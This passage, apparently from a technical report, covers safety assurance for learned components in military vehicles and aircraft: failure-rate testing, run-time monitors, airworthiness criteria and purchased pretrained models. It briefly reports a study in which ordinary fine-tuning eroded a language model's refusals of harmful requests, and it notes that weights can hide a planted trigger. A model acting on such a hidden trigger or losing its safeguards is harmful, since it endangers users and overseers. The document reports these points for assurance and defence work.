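Correlation also affects requirements that a program sets for each image. Pai derives such a requirement for his taxiing aircraft, where the probability that the learned component fails to report a no-entry sign must be at most 0.0002. The camera supplies 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software reports the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. If the images were independent, the component would meet its target if the network missed the sign in no more than 12.4 percent of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different probability model and allowed 19 percent.

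He then calculates that the test needs 26,393 independent samples for the measured error rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate, with at most a 0.001 chance of a larger difference. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of inputs. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples. For the truck's rate of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.0005, the same formula would require about 15 million samples.

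At a miss rate of 10 percent, the probability that the sign goes unreported would be about 0.00005 if the images were independent, well within the target. If the network instead always detected a given sign in all 12 images or in none, the probability would be 0.1, or 500 times the target. Real images fall between these extremes. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. That is reasonable only if the program also tests the requirement for the whole approach, because a network could meet the limit for single images and still leave too many signs unreported. Showing that the network meets the whole-approach requirement with 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

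### Weighting results by the operational profile

Dust can distort a test result in the same way as dusk. Suppose the truck's network misses 0.0005 of people in clear air and 0.01 in dust. With dust in 10 percent of encounters, the average is

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00145

With dust in 50 percent of encounters, the probability of a miss per encounter is 0.00525. Over 50 encounters with no backup, the expected number of misses rises from about 0.07 to 0.26, which moves the truck's probability level from Probable to Frequent.

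Learned components are especially sensitive to such changes. The National Academies attribute this to training, which tends to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones. For example, medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often make more errors when used at hospitals with many veterans or rural patients.

Testers can prepare for a change in the mix of conditions by reporting each condition separately. If 10 percent of the truck's 2,995 encounters were in dust, about 300 encounters without a miss would show only that the miss rate in dust is below 0.01. A unit that met dust half the time could have a miss rate as high as 0.005, even though the truck had passed its test. To claim a miss rate below 0.001 in dust, the program needs 2,995 encounters in dust without a miss.

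### A reliability model based on small cells

Dust and clear air are coarse groups. Dong and colleagues apply the same weighting to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. They write the failure probability as

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The calculation has four steps:

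1. Divide the input space into cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell during use, by spreading the weight of each recorded input smoothly over its surroundings.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the network's errors.
4. Add up the weighted results and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

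The first tests of the model used three artificial data sets whose inputs were points in a square. One came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, in which the points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

| Data set | Cells | Ordinary test error | Cell errors, unweighted | Cell errors, weighted by use | 97.5 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
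| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

In the Siemens example, weighting the cells by how often inputs fall in them raises the estimate by about 60 percent over a plain average, because the network makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The model assumes that the data represent actual use. If the test data do too, the weighted estimate and the ordinary test error estimate the same probability, yet the test error is nearly four times the weighted estimate's upper bound in the Siemens example and almost ten times with sparse data. The likely reason is how the model labels empty cells, which contain no recorded examples. It treats the network's own majority answer as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell appears to make no errors there. Sparse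 data leave more empty cells, which would explain why the gap is widest for the sparse set and narrowest for the dense one. Dong and colleagues interpret the low estimates as a sign of robust networks, but they concede that the labeling rule is a strong assumption where a network fails badly over a whole region.

Images need further shortcuts because dividing each color value into only ten steps would split the space of 256-by-256 color images into 10^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. Testing one cell took them about 7 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

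Dong and colleagues used the model to compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds images that an algorithm has altered to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent but lowered the estimated failure probability. It also lowered the estimate for a simulated underwater vehicle that recognized six objects. Adversarial training worked less well for a real wheeled robot that recognized five kinds of traffic signs, reducing average detection precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable overall.

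The model depends on seven assumptions:

1. Examples with different labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
2. The data represent the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label.
4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
6. The estimates for different cells are independent.
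7. For images, the random choice of cells accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

For the truck, the second and fourth assumptions are the most doubtful. Developers usually collect balanced training data, which do not match the mix of inputs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or estimating the profile from images recorded in service. The estimate needs no labels, so a fleet could update it with little effort. The fourth assumption can fail where the network has had little training, for example with people lying in dust at dusk. A program could use the model to identify common conditions with unstable results, but it should not use the upper bound in place of staged encounters.

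### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation can supply far more encounters than a test range, and testers can make it more efficient by creating dangerous conditions on purpose. This method, importance sampling, corrects for the unnatural mix by giving each result a weight. If dust occurs in 10 percent of real encounters but in half of the simulated ones, a miss in dust counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and a miss in clear air as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With the miss rates given earlier, 20,000 simulated encounters would produce about 100 misses in dust and 5 in clear air. The estimate is then

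(100 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8) / 20,000 = 0.00145

This equals the true average, but it rests on 105 misses, whereas the natural mix would produce only about 29.

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around an automated car to make dangerous maneuvers at critical moments, then weighted the results to recover the natural crash rate. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

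Multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues use for their image cells, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. For the truck, testers could simulate 1,000 scenes with a person in the path and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. They would vary those slightly to produce 1,000 new scenes with scores at least as low, and repeat the process until the lowest tenth fell below the braking threshold. If that happened at the fourth stage, the miss probability would be about 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, after 4,000 scenes. Random simulation would need 10,000 scenes to produce one miss on average. The method works only if scores fall gradually as scenes get harder, so it may overlook an isolated failure surrounded by scenes with high scores.

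Neither technique corrects an unrealistic simulator. Dong and colleagues think simulation is necessary, but that engineers must be able to justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and confirm it with some real tests. The truck's testers could recreate several hundred range encounters in the simulator and compare the network's real and simulated scores for each person. Scores are more useful here than misses because every encounter produces a score, while a few hundred encounters may produce no misses. If simulated dust lowers the scores much less than real dust does, the program should not count the simulated encounters in dust.

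### When an estimate may enter the fault tree

In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense prefers representative quantitative data for hazards but distrusts failure probabilities for software. These positions are compatible for a learned component, because a program can make up for missing historical data by testing its frozen network on a sample of the situations the network will meet. Civil aviation guidance normally keeps software errors out of quantitative fault trees, but Pai includes insufficient performance of the learned component as an event.

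The estimated failure probability belongs in the risk assessment of the whole system. It does not change the network's criticality index, and the program must still complete all the tasks for index 1. The estimate also does not cover ordinary faults in the surrounding software, such as a frozen camera image, unless the tests would have exposed them.

Analysts may enter an estimate in the fault tree if the weights are frozen, the trials are independent encounters that developers did not use to train or choose the network, and the mix of conditions matches a documented operational profile or testers have weighted the results to match it. Analysts should enter the upper bound, not the measured rate, because zero misses would otherwise give a failure probability of zero. If the program cannot meet these conditions, they should enter a probability of 1, following the convention of assuming that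 software always fails unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A reviewer also needs to know what the number covers. The truck's record might look like this.

| What to state | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | No braking request by the time the truck is 8 meters from the person |
| Software | Frozen weights, identified by checksum, with a braking threshold of 0.5 |
| Trials | 2,995 staged encounters with 150 volunteers at 12 sites, no failures |
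| Earlier attempts | One previous version, which failed its test |
| Estimate | At most 0.001 per encounter, at 95 percent confidence |
| Operational profile | Dust in 10 percent of encounters, according to six months of trip logs |
| Simulation | Used to find difficult scenes, not counted as trials |
| Not covered | Snow, and anyone who deliberately tries to deceive the network |
| Reasons to withdraw the estimate | Retraining, a new camera, or dust in more than 10 percent of encounters |

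Combining limits in a fault tree can lower the confidence level. If the network's limit and the lidar's limit each have 95 percent confidence, the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90 percent. A program that wants 95 percent for the pair can test each at 97.5 percent, which raises the number of encounters needed to test the network from 2,995 to 3,688.

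## Run-time monitors and airworthiness approval

Staged encounters can support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but supporting a rate of 1 in 50,000 would take the truck's testers about six years. Aircraft programs face the same limit with learned functions. Aviation authorities often recommend surrounding the learned function with simpler software that limits what it can do instead. The truck does not need an airworthiness approval, but its program can use the same architecture and copy the way aircraft programs negotiate over requirements that a design cannot meet.

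### How a military aircraft gets its approval

US military programs choose an aircraft's safety requirements from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). Section 14 covers system safety, for which programs normally apply MIL-STD-882, and Section 15 covers computer systems and software. In the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021), approval has three main steps:

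1. The program draws up a certification basis, which lists the criteria that apply to its aircraft. Each criterion comes with a standard that the design must meet and a method for showing that it does.
2. Engineers collect the evidence and write a compliance report.
3. The airworthiness authority approves the aircraft for flight. If the aircraft falls short of a criterion, engineers rate the risk on MIL-STD-882's scales, and an official has to accept it.

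Programs tailor the certification basis to their aircraft. An older US Air Force bulletin lets engineers omit a criterion if they document why it does not apply, for example because the aircraft has no propellers. They can also add a criterion where the handbook has nothing suitable. But they must set the basis without regard to whether the design complies, so a program cannot drop a software criterion just because its network would fail it. The program has to propose another standard or method that the authority will accept, or record the shortfall as a risk.

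Edition D of the handbook came out on 29 May 2026 after three years of work, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a post on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. The new edition separates the checks a program needs before flight testing from those it can finish later. Edition C will remain in use for some time because the US Air Force approves the exact version that each new design or major modification uses. Many European programs face similar criteria, since the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) follows edition C.

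### The Air Force advisory on learned functions

The US Air Force advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (AA-22-02, 26 October 2022) covers every aircraft the service owns, leases or operates. The Air Force uses "complex functions" to mean neural networks and other software that relies on learning instead of pre-programmed behavior. It warns that such functions can be nondeterministic and that the usual tests and analyses may not fully verify them. For a frozen network, only the verification concern matters much.

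Learned functions therefore "typically do not meet all" of the verification expectations in Section 15. Programs that use them for safety-critical work may have to develop specific architectures and a tailored set of standards and compliance methods. The advisory recommends only that programs consult the US Air Force's specialists early. It does not name an architecture, an acceptable failure rate or a substitute for code inspection. The Air Force did attach draft verification standards to its companion advisory on multicore processors, which gave programs using those chips a starting point.

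The advisory applies to all versions of the handbook, so edition D does not cancel it. No more specific guidance seems to have followed. A February 2026 copy of Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* lists nine public documents released after the advisory, and none of their titles mentions AI. A program starting now should check Section 15 of edition D for new text on learned functions before it proposes any tailoring.

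Aircraft can also fly without the standard approval. The US Air Force's *Non-Standard Airworthiness Assessment* (2023) defines a separate process for aircraft that the technical authority selects. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), commanders may fly missions when timely approval is not feasible.

### A learned controller, a monitor, a backup and a switch

The usual architecture comes from Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software without endangering the machine. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup that uses control laws from the older 747. The complex controller flies the aircraft nearly all the time, but safety depends on the simple one and on the logic that switches to it. ASTM International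 made this idea a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. A 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft under the name "run-time assurance".

Suppose the truck also has a learned driving controller, which sets its speed and steering, and that one road on its map ends at a ravine. The architecture would work as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 8 meters per second.
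2. An input manager checks the position and speed data and rejects values that are out of date or impossible.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still stop the truck before the ravine if the truck carried out the command.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motor and steering. If not, the switch connects the backup.
5. The backup, a few lines of hand-written code, brakes the truck to a stop. It keeps control until the truck meets conditions that engineers have set for handing control back.

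The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. If v is the truck's speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration, the truck needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the monitor checks every half second, and the switch and brakes take another quarter of a second, so t can be as long as 0.75 seconds. At 8 meters per second and a deceleration of 4 meters per second squared, the truck needs 6 + 8 = 14 meters to stop. If wet gravel halves the deceleration, it needs 22 meters. A monitor set for dry ground would work as designed but trigger the brakes too late to keep the truck out of the ravine.

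Engineers can inspect and test the monitor, switch and backup by ordinary methods, without interpreting any weights. The program must still complete the software tasks in MIL-STD-882E. As with the single lidar stop, having only one monitor leaves the learned controller at criticality index 1, and the monitor, switch and backup probably have index 1 too.

### How much risk remains

Suppose the learned controller issues an unsafe command 0.001 times per hour. The monitor detects 99.9 percent of these commands, and the backup recovers from 99 percent of those detected. The remaining rate of mishaps is the sum of the commands that the monitor misses and the recoveries that fail:

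0.001 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011 per hour

Failed recoveries account for about nine tenths of this, so a better monitor would hardly help.

| Design | Missed by the monitor, per hour | Recovery fails, per hour | Total per hour | Total over 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 0.055 |
| Detection improved to 0.9999 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
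| Recovery improved to 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | Just under 0.01 |
| Both improved to 0.9999 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 | Just under 0.001 |

Without a monitor, the truck would have five such mishaps in its life, so the architecture cuts their number by a factor of about 90. At 0.055 per life, a Catastrophic mishap is still Probable and its risk is High. Only the last row reaches Remote. Supporting its recovery rate of 0.9999 takes about 30,000 recoveries without a failure, by the zero-failure rule. A program could run most of these in simulation, since a backup that brakes in a straight line is easy to model.

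The calculation assumes that recovery is no harder after an unsafe command than at other times. Ice could make this assumption false if it both causes the learned controller to issue unsafe commands and lengthens the stopping distance. Test teams should start recoveries from situations in which the controller issued unsafe commands, because tests on a dry track would overstate the success rate.

### False alarms and badly timed switches

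A monitor that runs all the time can raise many false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. At two checks per second, the truck's monitor makes 7,200 checks per hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the truck makes 0.072 unnecessary stops per hour, or 360 over its life, compared with five stops for real unsafe commands. Suppose one unnecessary stop in 1,000 leads a crewed truck to rear-end it. That adds 0.000072 crashes per hour, more than six times the rate that remained with the monitor and backup in place. Most of these crashes would be less severe than a fall into a ravine, but a program that reports only the monitor's detection rate would leave them out.

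The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, shows how designers can limit the problem. It monitors a human pilot by comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers made it act at the last moment because pilots would not tolerate interruptions to normal low flying. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Because acting late leaves less room for error, a design like this needs a recovery maneuver that engineers can predict precisely.

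A correct alarm can also cause a switch to the backup controller at a bad moment. Braking to a stop is usually safe for a truck but not on a railroad crossing, and an aircraft about to touch down may be too slow to climb away. The program can give the truck's backup a map of places where it must not stop. Control can also pass back and forth repeatedly. If the backup returned control as soon as the truck slowed, the learned controller could speed up toward the ravine again and trigger another switch. The program can prevent this by keeping the truck stopped until a supervisor releases it.

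### Why a monitor may not prevent a missed detection

The truck's monitor can protect it from the ravine because the ravine is on the map, but a person who walks onto the road is not. If the monitor and the learned controller rely on the same network to detect people, both will miss anyone the network misses. The monitor will then calculate, correctly from its data, that driving on is safe. Its detection rate for this failure is zero, so the 0.999 in the calculation does not apply.

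At one encounter per 100 hours and the fault tree's miss rate of 0.001, missed people add 0.00001 mishaps per hour if nothing else stops the truck. That is almost as much as all the remaining risk from the learned controller. For each hazard, a reviewer should therefore ask which measurement triggers the monitor and whether that measurement comes from the component being monitored.

A separate sensor can supply the missing measurement, as the truck's lidar does, although dust and other common causes of failure limit its value. The program could also use the network's own scores, for example by slowing the truck whenever a score is between 0.2 and the braking threshold of 0.5. This would have helped the soldier crouching at dusk, whose image scored 0.31, but not someone whose image scored 0.02. It would also slow the truck for many shadows.

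Another option is a monitor with a light sensor that caps the truck's speed at 4 meters per second at dusk. The cap would shorten the braking distance from 8 meters to 2, and it would not depend on detecting anyone.

### Flight tests with learned agents

The best-known military flight tests of this kind of architecture used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Force had used it for decades to imitate other aircraft. Experimental software can fly the X-62A within set limits. If the aircraft exceeds them, its safety system disconnects the software and returns control to the F-16's normal flight controls and a safety pilot.

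In December 2022, learned agents flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, including simulated combat against virtual opponents. The test team reported no major problems but said some results differed from simulation. In 2023, agents flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded the work, reported in April 2024 that the aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were aboard and could turn the agents off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft while agents controlled it.

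DARPA also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers could hardly have made changes that quickly if each new agent had needed full certification, so safety must have depended largely on the flight limits and the pilots. The Air Force Test Center now lets its delegated chief engineers issue flight releases for modifications that comply with MIL-HDBK-516C.

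These flights are good evidence that a test team can contain a learned controller, but they reveal little about its failure rate. Even if all 21 flights had gone without an intervention, the zero-failure rule would show only that the rate was below about 13 percent per flight, and the software changed between flights. The flights also tested only maneuvering, so they do not show whether a monitor would catch a network that failed to recognize a person.

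Later tests have extended the approach to other aircraft. In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Helsing's Centaur agent in control and a safety pilot aboard. The agent flew practice combat beyond visual range, on the third flight against a real Gripen D. The US Air Force's two prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was integrating mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI on them. Such software does not necessarily use machine learning, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to take over, so more of the recovery must be automatic. A remote operator can help only if the radio link works and there is enough time.

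### Civil standards for machine learning

Civil aviation authorities accept DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. The worse the effect of a failure, the more objectives the developer has to meet, up to 71 at Level A, which applies to catastrophic failures. Many objectives involve tracing requirements to code and testing the code against them. DO-178C sets no failure probability for software, but Pai expects regulators to demand both a rigorous process and a numerical safety target for learned components. He notes that current guidance does not explain how to derive performance requirements from such a target.

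His taxiing example also shows how designers can make a learned component easier to approve. The pilot is still responsible for spotting no-entry signs, and the network only adds a warning. Analysts therefore rate the loss of that warning as minor, with an allowable probability of 0.001 per flight hour. MIL-STD-882E's guidance uses the unmitigated severity, so the same loss could receive a much worse rating under it. A civil approval therefore does not transfer directly to a military program.

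The main civil effort to fill the gap is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard of SAE International and EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* says the committee began it because existing standards could not be reliably used for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, the two organizations aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

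The same page lists a separate report, targeted for mid-2027, on gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. Developers often train combat agents this way, so the first edition may suit a military program's camera network better than its learned pilot.

The regulators' documents are also unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment until February 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap sets a direction but contains no requirements for applicants to meet. Military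 & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both regulators as still developing their guidance.

### Whether military authorities accept civil evidence

Britain's military regulator has gone furthest in pointing programs to this civil work. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists EASA's guidance, the AMLAS method and the unfinished SAE and EUROCAE standard as material "available for consideration". A program can use them to prepare its proposal, but the regulator must still agree to the assurance approach for each certified aircraft. DO-178C has a more established status because the notice lists it among the regulator's existing assurance frameworks.

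The British notice gives more technical advice than the American advisory. It recommends that early projects freeze the model after training, use it only within a defined range of conditions and bound the system's behavior with monitors developed by traditional methods. The Military Aviation Authority does not think it can yet prescribe a way to deal with the verification problems without such architectural measures. The Authority also warns that testing in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and that testing does not replace development assurance. For aircraft in service, it expects programs to keep looking for evidence that contradicts their safety claims. The 2025 notice covers safety-related systems, a broader class than the safety-critical systems covered by the Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024).

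The US Air Force's 2022 advisory cites no civil standard for machine learning, and the Army aviation office's plan to credit civil standards was still unfinished in 2024. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military efforts lagged behind civil ones. It proposed a NATO standardization agreement after a case study of a camera system that guides aerial refueling. Without such an agreement, a US program that wants credit for a civil method has to write the method into its certification basis and get the airworthiness authority to approve it, preferably before training starts.

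## Commercial pretrained models as non-developmental items

When a program buys a model, most of the training is over before the program begins. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the model is a non-developmental item, which is something a program uses but did not develop, such as a commercial product or software from an earlier program. The standard's definition of software includes these items, so engineers rate a purchased model like any other software. A commercial detector that alone controlled the truck's brakes would have a software criticality index of 1.

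### What the supplier may not release

According to an appendix in the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), vendors of commercial and other non-developmental software commonly release only compiled programs, which reviewers can hardly read. Vendors may withhold design documents, test results and failure reports, or may never have written them. Some sell the documents at premium prices. If the documents are missing, the Department expects the acquisition program to analyze the product from the outside as thoroughly as it can.

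The program must take at least six steps. The first four are the usual ones, from functional hazard analysis to a tailored level of rigor. The last two are to collect evidence that the level-of-rigor tasks are complete and to define the risk from any the program cannot complete. For a purchased detector with software criticality index 1, that risk is High by default.

The handbook also gives an example of a score for comparing products:

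M = 100 × (confidence × influence × complexity) / 125

Confidence reflects the product's history and documentation, and influence reflects its effect on the system's safety. Complexity is the average of three ratings, for safety, testability and integration. A product that scores 5 on all three factors gets 100 percent. If the truck's program gives a closed detector 2 for confidence, 1 for influence because it controls the brakes, and 2 for complexity, the score is 3.2 percent. Buying every available document might raise confidence to 5, but the score would still be only 8 percent. The score rightly reflects the detector's control over the brakes, but it is not a probability of safe operation. The Department offers it as one possible approach.

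### Wrapping, isolation and removing functions

The Department of Defense recommends reducing the product's influence on safety-critical functions and warns that simply trusting the product "virtually guarantees that a hazard will occur" at some point. One way to reduce that influence is a wrapper, a layer of the program's own software that checks every input to the product and every output from it. A wrapper could stop the truck if an image had an old time stamp, a score fell outside the range from 0 to 1, or a result took longer than 0.2 seconds. It could not detect that the product had missed a person, since a low score is valid output, so the truck would still need its lidar.

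Another remedy is to remove functions that the system does not need. The handbook describes a Navy program that kept an operating system's file editor so that maintenance staff could install software patches. Sailors found the editor and used it to make their own fixes, one of which overrode a safety interlock and could have led to an accidental weapon launch. Engineers cannot delete one ability from a trained model the way they can delete a file editor, so they have to restrict what the model can access.

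The program also needs to know when the product changes. If the vendor will not announce changes, engineers can compare the files of two versions, though this usually shows only that something is different. Lockheed Martin's safety engineers tried identifying the features that mattered to safety and watching only those for changes. This proved difficult because a change elsewhere could affect those features indirectly. This risk is lower when the developers kept the parts of the software separate. A neural network lacks that separation, so a program has to rerun all its safety tests on every new version.

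### Three purchases for the truck

The evidence available to the buyer depends heavily on the kind of model.

- **An open-weight vision backbone.** A backbone turns an image into general features, and its developer has published the weights. The truck's developers add a small final part that detects people, then fine-tune the whole network, which means they continue training it on their own images.
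- **A closed detection model.** A vendor supplies a finished detector that runs on the truck, but not its weights in readable form.
- **A general language model.** A hosted commercial model drafts convoy orders, and an officer approves them. A wrong road or departure time could send trucks through a crowded market.

| Evidence | Open-weight backbone, fine-tuned | Closed detection model | General language model |
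|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Usually a description of the original images; full records of the program's own | A summary, unless the contract requires more | A broad description, rarely the text itself |
| Training | Often a paper and code; full records of the fine-tuning | Usually a trade secret | An outline |
| Versions | A fixed file with a checksum | A fixed file, until the vendor updates it | A name and date; the host controls the model |
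| Known failures | Public research and the program's tests | The vendor's list and the program's tests | The developer's reports, public research and the program's tests |
| Impossible tasks | Trace weights to requirements; define the behavior of every weight | The same, plus inspect the code, measure structural coverage and look for unused code | The same as for the closed model, plus separate critical functions from others |

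The vendor of a closed model could do some of these tasks itself or let an independent reviewer do them under a confidentiality agreement. The tasks in the first column are impossible even with full access.

The last entry for the language model makes updates expensive to test. When developers update a function at indexes 1 to 3, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities require regression testing at the same level of rigor for any software not partitioned from it. A language model uses the same weights to draft orders, translate letters and write code, so the task, read literally, would require the convoy program to test all these abilities after an update. A program would probably have to tailor the task to the kinds of order it uses.

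Fine-tuning also changes the backbone's status. Under the handbook, commercial software that a program modifies becomes developed software and must meet all the requirements for it. The truck's program would then be responsible for a network whose original training it cannot fully document. If the program instead froze the backbone and trained only the final part, the backbone would remain a commercial item with a known checksum, and only the final part would count as developed software.

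### Why service history transfers badly

A widely sold model already has a record of use in other systems. The Department of Defense expects such a record to provide "some clues" about safety, depending on how much data exists and whether it applies to the new system.

Suppose a vendor developed its detector for forklifts. In two years it has handled 2 million encounters with people, and nobody has reported a miss. This record can still be weaker evidence than the 2,995 staged encounters the truck's testers need, because few of the encounters may match the truck's weakest condition, outdoors at dusk. If only one in 10,000 did, just 200 are relevant. If the vendor also replaced the model every three months, only about 25 of those belong to the version now on sale. By the zero-failure rule, 25 encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate at dusk is below about 11 percent.

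Even that figure is valid only if someone would have reported a miss. A forklift driver who sees a person and brakes may never notice that the detector missed that person, so the vendor's record may contain only the misses that ended in an injury.

### Measured effects of new versions and fine-tuning

Hosted models can change while their product name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Software that expected plain code would have failed on these marks, although a person would have ignored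 them. The convoy program's wrapper could fail in the same way if it read roads and times from a drafted order.

OpenAI offered dated versions, which made the comparison possible. A buyer who specifies a dated version can avoid silent changes until the supplier withdraws it. The convoy program can also run a fixed set of test requests every day and block new orders if the answers change too much.

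Fine-tuning can improve a model on the buyer's images while making it worse on others. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared training a whole pretrained network with training only its last layer. Across ten data sets, training the whole network raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on images like those used for fine-tuning, but lowered it by about 7 points on images from a different distribution. Training the last layer first and then the whole network avoided most of the loss. For the truck, fine-tuning on daylight images could weaken detection in conditions that the original backbone handled well. Testers should compare the frozen and fine-tuned versions on images taken at dusk and in dust before choosing one.

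Fine-tuning can make a language model lose behavior that nobody meant to change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests it complied with rose from about 5 percent to more than 30 percent. The experiment shows that a supplier's test results may no longer apply after harmless-looking fine-tuning, although refusing harmful requests is not the behavior that keeps the truck from hitting people.

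### Model cards, system cards and bills of materials

A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. Some contain facts a safety engineer can use. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-weight backbone trained on 142 million images and reports that it performed 25.7 percent worse on photographs of household objects from Africa than on those from Europe. A program that plans to use the truck in Africa could respond by adding test images from there.

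Many model cards leave out the information that matters most for a hazard analysis. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often, while the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left empty. Large developers have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave them an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the weakest areas.

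System cards cover a whole product, including its filters and tools, and for leading language models they often run to more than a hundred pages. They help identify failure modes because developers describe odd behavior that their testers found, but they are weak evidence of a failure rate for the convoy program because the seller chose the tests and seldom tested anything like a convoy order.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, data sets and software libraries in a product. It can reveal a common cause of failure. If the truck's detector and a second vendor's "independent" camera check use the same backbone, they may miss the same people. The program should ask for this list before it counts the second product as a safeguard. The list cannot show how the product behaves or reveal a hidden trigger planted in the weights.

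### Government contracts for frontier models

The Pentagon has bought access to the most capable commercial models ("frontier models") faster than it has written guidance on their safety. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), the department announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in summer 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and launched a department-wide platform, GenAI.mil, that December. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to deploy AI on classified networks with eight companies, listed by Breaking Defense (2026): Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle. DW reported that Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use.

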